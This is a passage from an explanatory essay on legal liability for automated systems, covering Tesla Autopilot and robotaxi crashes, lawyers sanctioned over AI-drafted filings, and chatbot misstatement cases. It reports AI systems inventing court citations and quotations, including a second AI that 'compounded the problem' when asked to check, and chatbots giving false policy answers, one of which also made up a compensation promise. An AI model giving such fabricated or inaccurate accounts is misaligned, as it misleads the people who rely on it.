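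Some regulatory rules don't require manipulation to be deliberate. The CFTC can bring civil cases over reckless manipulation, which might cover a company that gave a system direct access to the market without testing how it behaved. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, goes further. It treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. A regulator enforcing that rule could start with the orders, without first finding a person who meant to deceive anyone.

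## Who is to blame when a person was supposed to be supervising?

The law usually expects a driver who uses automation to keep watching and to step in, whereas a trading firm can leave its software running unattended all night. If the driver stops watching and someone gets hurt, the court has to consider the responsibility of both the driver and the company whose product made watching seem unnecessary.

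### Cruise control

American judges first dealt with this problem in speeding cases. In State v. Packin (1969), a New Jersey driver blamed his cruise control for his speed. The appeals court held that someone who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving, and is responsible if the device fails to do what the law requires of a driver.

In State v. Baker (1977), Kansas police caught a driver doing 77 miles an hour in a 55 zone. He said the cruise control had stuck while accelerating and wouldn't switch off. Courts elsewhere had excused drivers whose brakes or throttles suddenly failed, but the Kansas judges refused to excuse Baker because he had chosen to let the cruise control do part of the driving, whereas every driver has to rely on brakes and a throttle.

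The reasoning extends easily to driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver must keep supervising. But Packin and Baker were contesting their own convictions, and nobody had sued the company that made the cruise control. The judges held the drivers responsible, which leaves open whether a manufacturer can be responsible too.

### Two supervisors in criminal court

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a system that would do all the driving, but its test cars still carried a backup driver, who that night was Rafaela Vasquez. Investigators found that a television show had been streaming on her phone and that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She said she had only been listening to the show.

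The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't prosecute, named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one.

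A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation. The county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber had announced in 2019, without much explanation, that there was no basis for criminal liability. One difficulty in charging Uber was that a prosecutor would have had to prove that several decisions by different employees added up to a crime by the company, whereas the case against Vasquez concerned one person's conduct on one evening.

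In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, turned on. The car left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles an hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely sold system of this kind. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

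Prosecutors didn't charge Tesla and appear never to have explained why. They would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the company was grossly negligent in selling a legal product that came with warnings for drivers to pay attention. Because both defendants gave up their right to a trial, no jury decided how far a person may rely on a machine before inattention becomes a crime.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

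Benavides v. Tesla is the most detailed examination of a carmaker's share of the blame. In early 2019 George McGee bought a Model S for his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo, Florida. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that on April 25 he was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the rest of what happened.

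Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control wouldn't brake while he pressed the pedal, but the car kept steering itself. About a minute later he dropped the phone and reached down to the floor for it.

The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, giving only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

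McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs. He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum, and they continued their case against Tesla.

### What was wrong with the car

Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial on strict liability claims over defective design and inadequate warnings, and dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and misrepresentation. Florida judges use two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary buyer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unsafe.

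The plaintiffs said that the car lacked three things, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla:

- a limit on where Autopilot would work
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The first complaint closely followed Tesla's own manual, which said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, though Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six companies, and Tesla didn't reply.

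The plaintiffs supported their second complaint with McGee's own record with Autopilot. Tesla judged attention mainly by the pressure of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but did not seriously restrict his use of the system.

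Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought a change Tesla made in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, since McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot that day. This is the best answer to Tesla's strongest argument on causation, that people drop phones in ordinary cars too. But it is only a partial answer, because Cummings conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and there is no way to test this.

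The marketing evidence was vivid but harder to connect to McGee. A 2016 Tesla video said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that before long "having a human intervene will decrease safety". But McGee said that Musk's statements hadn't influenced his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the video. He did recall watching clips of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* notes that the judge also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's remarks out of context.

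Musk's remarks could still help show what an ordinary buyer would expect, whether or not McGee had heard them. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. The great majority understood the system, but 7 percent of all Tesla's customers would be a lot of people.

### From $129 million to $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury found that Tesla's defective product and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million.

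| | Benavides family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| McGee's 67 percent | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | | | $200 million |
| **Tesla's total** | | | **$242.6 million** |

In Florida each party normally pays only its own share. In a state where victims can collect everything from any one wrongdoer, these victims could have sought the full $129 million from Tesla. Instead, they bore the risk that McGee couldn't pay his $86.4 million share, as few drivers could, and they got whatever he had agreed to pay in the settlement.

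The percentages would matter even more if the same crash happened today and McGee were the one injured. Under a Florida law passed in 2023, after the actual crash, a person who is more than half to blame for their own injuries usually recovers nothing. With 67 percent of the blame, McGee would recover nothing from Tesla.

Punitive damages are meant to punish, so the jury didn't divide them. To award them, it needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, far more than strict liability requires. The jury could consider Tesla's wealth, as long as the award wouldn't ruin the company. The $200 million was about 0.02 percent of Tesla's value at the time. Before the trial, Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

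### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised nothing new, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

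The Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida judges a product by the technology of the year it was made. It says buyers then didn't expect a car to restrict where they used driver assistance or to watch them with a camera. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could have caused other accidents, because a car that stops for a hazard that isn't there may be hit from behind. Finally, it warns that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding others.

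This last point would be more persuasive if the plaintiffs had asked only for extra equipment. Limiting where Autopilot works would take little invention, since the car already had enough information about the road to cap its speed at 45. The Chamber also says that McGee "overrode every safety feature", which goes beyond the facts the two sides agreed on before trial. He had overridden the speed cap, but Autopilot stayed on to some degree and the car kept steering. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also turned off the emergency braking.

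Tesla's case against the punitive damages looks stronger. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that Florida courts have nearly abolished them in cases about defective cars. It relies on Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Federal judges applying Florida law usually follow the state's appeals courts unless they have good reason to think its supreme court would disagree. The Foundation also argues that punishment makes no sense when somebody else was mostly to blame, but a company can behave outrageously and still be the smaller cause of a crash.

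Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to cancel the punitive damages or cap them at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The punitive damages are about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensation but 4.7 times Tesla's share of it, so the result depends on which figure the judges use. The states want the cap based on Tesla's share, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The Foundation wants them no higher than the compensation Tesla owes, or about $43 million.

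The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, says that Tesla put Autopilot on the road before it was safe and has refused to accept responsibility from the start. The plaintiffs can also point out that a jury saw Tesla's internal evidence and that the trial judge readily upheld the jury's verdict. Tesla had also told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, until an independent researcher managed to retrieve it. In October 2025 the court penalized the company for conduct it called "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reports.

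### Trials that Tesla won

Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. In one case, Justine Hsu's Model S had swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street while Autopilot was on, and the airbag injured her face. The jury awarded her nothing in April. Tesla had warned drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets, and Hsu, who was driving, had ignored the warning.

The second trial was about Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles in 2019 and hit a tree. Lee died and his two passengers were seriously injured. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear Autopilot had been on. After four days the jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

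In Benavides, both sides agreed that Autopilot was engaged, at least partly. The plaintiffs could argue that its design invited inattention even when it worked as Tesla intended, so they didn't have to prove that the software had malfunctioned. The victims were standing at the roadside and had never agreed to anything in Tesla's manual. A jury that has to choose between blaming a careless driver and blaming a carmaker may well blame the driver, but this jury could blame both and still compensate people who had done nothing wrong. Three trials are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

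Tesla has avoided jury trials in other cases by settling them. One case concerned the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine parked across a California highway in 2023 with Autopilot on. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in September that the terms were confidential. The judge had already allowed claims that Tesla misled customers through Autopilot's name and Musk's statements, so a trial would have raised many of the same issues as Benavides.

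### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators play a similar part when complex systems fail. They absorb the blame for events they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made a series of fatal mistakes. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

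Vasquez's case fits this pattern in part. Her job was to watch a car that almost always drove itself and step in on the rare occasions when it failed, which people are known to do badly. Uber designed that job, removed the second person who might have kept her alert, and faced no charges. But she had a steering wheel and a brake, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

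McGee is a poorer example because he had real control and used some of it, choosing the road and the speed. Even the plaintiffs' side accepted that he was better able than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. In a more extreme case, a Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Blaming the software for a crash like that would be as wrong as any of the misplaced blame Elish describes.

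Her argument is more useful if it doesn't depend on the operator being innocent. In the last five seconds before the crash, McGee could have looked up, and Tesla could do very little. In the three months before it, Tesla had 23 records of his inattention and could have locked him out. Both had control at different times, and a civil jury can recognize this by assigning each a percentage of the fault. A criminal court can't divide guilt that way. Prosecutors could charge the company too, but in Arizona and California they charged only the driver. The contrast will be even sharper for cars with no supervising driver to share the blame.

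### Lawyers who didn't check

Lawyers who use AI to write court papers are supervisors too, and they have much better control than a driver because they can take an hour to check a page and the paper has no effect until they file it. A lawyer who signs a paper in an American federal court certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. Judges have applied this rule to AI much as the New Jersey court applied the traffic laws to cruise control.

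UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 225 of these cases in federal courts in the first three months of 2026. Most involve court decisions that an AI system invented.

Brian Mitchell, a San Francisco patent lawyer, did more checking than most, but all of it was by machine. He represented Magpul, a maker of firearms accessories, in a patent lawsuit in Pennsylvania, and had to explain what ten terms in its patents meant. He uploaded the patents and the correspondence with the patent office and asked an AI system to find supporting quotations, then to confirm that they were word for word, then to double-check. He gave the results to a second AI system, which didn't catch the errors and, he said, "compounded the problem". According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, only two of the 48 citations in his filing were real.

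Mitchell told the judge that both systems were "top of the line" and that he had made a tremendous error of judgment. When Magpul's new lawyers argued that the company shouldn't be punished, the judge replied that she expected any sanction to fall on Mitchell. The USPTO then disciplined him separately in In re Mitchell, posting an order in August 2026 that publicly reprimanded him. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (2026) describes it as the office's first discipline order based on AI use. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) had already warned that AI output could contain serious errors if people didn't verify it thoroughly.

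Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, addresses why using a second AI to check the first didn't relieve Mitchell of responsibility. The person who signs has the duty to check, and handing the check to another machine is one more delegation. A second system may also fail in the same way as the first, especially if it works from the first one's output. Mitchell had the documents and could have searched them for the 48 quotations in an afternoon at most.

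A second AI might still catch mistakes that a tired person would miss, and AI systems are improving quickly. If one could reliably match every quotation to its source, a judge might eventually accept its use as part of a reasonable inquiry. But a lawyer would need a reason to trust it beyond its own assurance that everything was correct, which was all Mitchell had.

The duty also covers lawyers who did not use AI themselves. ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* describes a patent case in which one lawyer had used AI and the judge held all four lawyers responsible for failing to check. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reprimanded a lawyer who had filed his client's AI-assisted research without checking it (Law360's *3rd Circ. Scolds Atty For Using Client's AI Hallucinations* quotes the judges expressing disappointment).

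Judges differ far more over the penalty than over the duty. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares two appeals courts that agreed on the duty. One imposed serious consequences for errors that caused widespread harm, while the other only admonished a lawyer whose errors were limited and had not harmed anyone's case.

Whether a lawyer is honest afterwards often affects the penalty. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for an unverified AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming when asked about it. Another lawyer lost the right to appear before the Ninth Circuit for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, imposed a matching suspension from the immigration courts. By contrast,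 Choe-Groves (2026), a judge hearing a case in Delaware, declined to punish a lawyer who understood how serious his mistake was, but warned that a repeat might be treated differently.

In all these cases the company that made the AI system paid nothing. A judge disciplining a lawyer does not have to decide whether a software developer shares the blame, as the Florida jury did with Tesla. Judges do sometimes divide responsibility among the lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes another Delaware case, in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the professional rules by filing a brief with authorities that AI had made up. She fined two of them but not the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it anyway.

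## Who is responsible when nobody is driving?

Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad could be prosecuted because each should have been watching the road. A robotaxi has no one with that duty, because its automated driving system does all the driving in its permitted conditions. After a crash, police have no driver to ticket, prosecutors have none to charge, and a jury can't assign two-thirds of the blame to a driver, as one did with George McGee.

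Other people may still be at fault when a driverless car is in a crash. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and killed a passenger. NBC's Shaban reported that this was the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, but nobody blamed the Waymo.

### Finding a stand-in for the driver

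Traffic laws impose duties on drivers, so legislators who wanted to allow driverless cars had to decide who would have those duties. Under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), the operator was whoever caused the self-driving technology to engage. That rule suited an owner pressing a button in their own car, but a robotaxi passenger who taps "start ride" arguably engages the technology too. Legislators changed the rule in 2019, and under the current text, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the automated driving system itself is "deemed to be the operator" whenever it is engaged.

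This provision makes it legal to have no licensed human aboard, but it covers only the state's traffic rules, so it doesn't help someone the car has injured. The car's owner, the ride network or both must insure a robotaxi, according to Public.Law's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements*. But a liability insurer pays only if somebody is legally liable. *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026) found no reported Florida decision on an injury involving a fully autonomous car.

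Arizona also treats the engaged system as the driver under its traffic rules. But under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, anyone who wants to run cars without human drivers must first file a statement that the cars can obey the state's traffic laws, and the police can then ticket the person or company that filed it.

California took longer. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", which is not a fine. Critics cited by the trucking magazine Land Line complained that the law didn't specify what would follow a notice. According to The Washington Times (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since said it will investigate and can restrict,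 suspend or revoke the company's permit if the problem continues.

A permit is worth far more to a robotaxi company than the price of a traffic fine. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. It then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The DMV could act without waiting for a victim or proving anyone careless, but restricting a permit doesn't compensate anybody.

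Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in making a company responsible. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorize it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. If someone in the car is able to take over, the Act calls that person the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge them with offences such as speeding while the car is driving itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose their immunity if they don't take over in time when the car signals them to. Cars with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

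Since 2021, German law has allowed a car to drive without a driver in an approved area if a "technical supervisor" can reach it remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, but can switch it off or approve a maneuver it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down truck. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that somebody does this job. The keeper must also compensate injured people, up to a cap, even if they can't prove that anyone was careless. Victims therefore don't need to blame the supervisor to get this compensation, which reduces the risk that a remote worker becomes the new "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for the system's failures. A prosecutor could still charge a supervisor who approved a dangerous maneuver.

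### What has reached the courts

The first known lawsuit over a self-driving car crash was Nilsson v. General Motors (GM), filed in January 2018. Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a Chevrolet Bolt that GM was testing. He said the Bolt began changing lanes, then veered back and knocked him down. GM said he had been riding between lanes and moved into the side of the car. The police report also faulted him for passing before it was safe, according to The News Wheel's *GM Settles With Motorcyclist Who Claimed Self-Driving Bolt Hit Him*.

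A test driver was at the wheel of the Bolt, as Jalopnik's *GM Settles Lawsuit With Motorcyclist Over Crash With Self-Driving Chevy Bolt* notes, but Nilsson's complaint didn't rest on that person's carelessness. His lawyers, Lemberg Law, argued that GM owed him a duty to have its car obey traffic laws, and that the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it broke that duty. Nilsson wanted to have to show only bad driving, as he would against a human motorist, without paying experts to find the flaw in GM's software. No judge ruled on whether he could, because GM settled within five months, as Insurance Journal reported.

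The injury that ended Cruise, GM's robotaxi business, happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then pulled toward the curb and dragged her about 20 feet, as Kropka describes in *Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits*. Cruise could plausibly blame the first driver for putting her in front of its car. It had a much weaker excuse for the dragging, since a human who had just run somebody over would normally get out and look.

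Nobody had to argue this in court. Cruise settled with the woman for a reported $8 million to $12 million, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, penalized Cruise $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that let it avoid a trial. Both penalties were for what people at the company had reported. Prosecutors know how to prove a false report, but charging Cruise over the driving would have raised the same difficulty as charging Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death.

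Jenifer Hanki's lawsuit against Waymo and Alphabet raises the driving itself. In February 2025 Hanki was cycling in a San Francisco bike lane past a Waymo that had stopped to let four passengers out. Her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025), in *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, allege that:

- the car had stopped in a no-stopping zone
- a passenger opened a rear door into her path, and the car's "Safe Exit" feature, which should have warned the passenger, failed
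- she hit the door and was thrown against a second Waymo that was pulling into the bike lane

A passenger opened the door, but the passengers left, and the complaint accuses Waymo of declining to identify them. It combines Nilsson's theory, that the company broke the traffic laws through its cars, with a product liability claim over the design of the drop-off and warning systems. It also alleges battery, an intentional wrong, on the ground that Waymo was substantially certain its cars would injure cyclists this way. Battery looks like the hardest claim to win, because knowing that a large fleet will eventually hurt some cyclist is different from intending to hurt this one. In October 2026, Baller Alert described the plaintiff's allegations as still unproven.

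Passengers may have to take their claims to private arbitration instead of court. Gino Wilkins, a Cruise employee, was hurt while riding in one of the company's cars as an ordinary customer, and he sued for negligence and product liability. In July 2026 a California appeals court sent the case to arbitration because he had agreed to the app's terms, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026). The terms ran to about 31 phone screens, and the arbitration section began on the twelfth. Hanki never agreed to any terms with Waymo, so she can't be sent to arbitration on that basis.

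Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. In the best-known lawsuit about it, filed that August, shareholders alleged that the company had exaggerated how safe the service was. Their case concerns what Tesla told investors, so a verdict wouldn't decide who is responsible when a robotaxi hits someone. No injury claim against the service appears to have reached judgment.

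As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a company must pay for an injury caused by a car that nobody was supervising. Settling suits both sides because the victim gets money without years of appeals, and the company avoids handing over its safety data, facing a jury that has no careless driver to blame, and setting a precedent for every later crash. A robotaxi's cameras and sensors also record the crash in detail, so there is less to dispute.

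### Compared with whom?

Courts judge negligence by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, but they haven't decided what to compare a machine driver with. The obvious choice is a careful human driver. In 2023, the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman proposed that a "computer driver" should owe the same duty of care as a human one, and that the manufacturer should be responsible for any breach.

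After a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in 2023, the company simulated the crash and compared the car with NIEON, its model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger. Waymo concluded that the crash was unavoidable, Fortune (2023) reported. NIEON is a tougher standard than the average motorist, but Waymo built the model and ran the simulation itself.

A judge could instead compare the car with other automated systems, which react faster than people and don't get tired. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who worked on Thaler's patent cases, has argued that once machines are reliably safer than people, even human drivers should have to meet the machines' standard. Or a judge could set aside how the car drove in the particular crash and ask whether its design was defective.

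Suppose a robotaxi is driving at the speed limit of 25 miles an hour along a street lined with delivery vans. Leo, a pedestrian, steps out from between two of them, 43 feet ahead. The car starts braking after half a second and has slowed to about 10 miles an hour when it hits him and breaks his leg.

A careful human driver takes around a second and a half to react. At 25 miles an hour the car covers 55 feet in that time, so a human would have hit Leo at full speed. If 25 was a reasonable speed for that street, the robotaxi did better than a person could have, so Leo loses his case.

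A comparable automated system might have avoided Leo. Suppose a rival company's cars slow to 20 mph beside parked vans. With the same reaction time and brakes as the first company's car, one of them would have stopped about ten feet short of him. If the court uses the rival's system as the standard, Leo wins, though his lawyers would need the rival's data to prove that its car would have stopped, and the first company would object to being compared with the best car on the market.

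**A defect in design** depends on more than this one crash. Leo's lawyers would argue that slowing beside vans was a reasonable alternative design. The company might answer that the rival's cars slow down so often that other drivers rear-end them, and that those cars injure more people per mile overall. If the evidence supported that, the company's design would probably not be defective, and Leo would lose. In California, however, once Leo showed that the design caused his injury, the company would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

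A jury can also apply the human standard in two ways. Suppose it decides that a careful driver would have slowed to 20 miles an hour beside the vans. A human at that speed would still have hit Leo, because the car would have traveled 44 feet in the second and a half a human takes to react. The robotaxi reacts faster and would have stopped in time. The company therefore wins if the jury compares the robotaxi's result with a careful human's, but loses if the jury asks whether the robotaxi would have avoided Leo by slowing down as a careful human would. The second approach is closer to ordinary negligence law, which requires a driver with unusually quick reflexes to slow down where others would.

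In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. Even if Waymo is right, the car could still have been going too fast.

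In Britain or Germany, Leo might not have to choose a standard for judging the car's driving. Under a British statute of 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the car's keeper would compensate Leo for his leg injury on a similar basis. In both countries, his own carelessness in stepping out could reduce the payment. The insurer and the manufacturer would then argue over how well the car should have driven, and Leo wouldn't have to wait for the outcome.

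## Who is responsible for what a chatbot says?

Unlike a robotaxi company, which has no driver to blame, a company whose chatbot gives a false answer can still blame the user. Most chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong, and companies sued over a false answer often argue that the user should have checked it. Judges have accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others. It fits some lawsuits badly because the answer harmed someone other than the user who could have checked it.

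### Two promises

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline charges less when passengers travel because of a death in the family. The website's chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. That was wrong, and the same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for the flights there and back, then spent months asking for the discount. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

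In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase is his, though many writers, including Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website.

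Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes someone who reasonably relies on it to lose money. He therefore didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract for an airline.

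A Chinese user sued over a chatbot's promise of compensation and got nothing. In June 2025 he asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated the mistake and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it turned out to be wrong. After he pasted in details from the university's website, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

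The court ruled against him in December 2025. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, the judges gave four reasons why the promise didn't bind the company that ran the chatbot:

- Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be the company's agent in law or its messenger.
- The company hadn't used the chatbot to make or deliver any such promise.
- Nobody could reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind.
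- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the chatbot generated.

The judges then considered whether the company had been careless. They found that it had put prominent warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and used standard techniques to make answers more accurate. The man also couldn't show that he had missed an application or lost any money. A judge from the court, commenting on the case, advised the public to check what chatbots tell them and never to let one make decisions for them.

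The first of the four reasons, that a chatbot isn't a legal person, can't explain why the two cases came out differently, because Air Canada's chatbot wasn't one either. The subject of each chatbot's answer explains more of the difference. Air Canada decides when it gives refunds, its website is the natural place to ask about them, and a 90-day window for requesting one is an ordinary rule. The Chinese company had no authority over the university, and few people would expect it to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer.

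Suppose Ana had asked the wholesaler's chatbot whether she could return the porcelain cups, and it had told her she had 30 days. Under Rivers's reasoning, she would have a good claim if she had bought the cups because of that answer. If a general-purpose chatbot had given her the same answer, the wholesaler would owe her nothing, and the chatbot's provider could cite its warnings in its defense.

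In May 2026, a German appeals court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result to Moffatt. It held a medical practice liable for false commercial claims made by its website's chatbot and rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Google's own words

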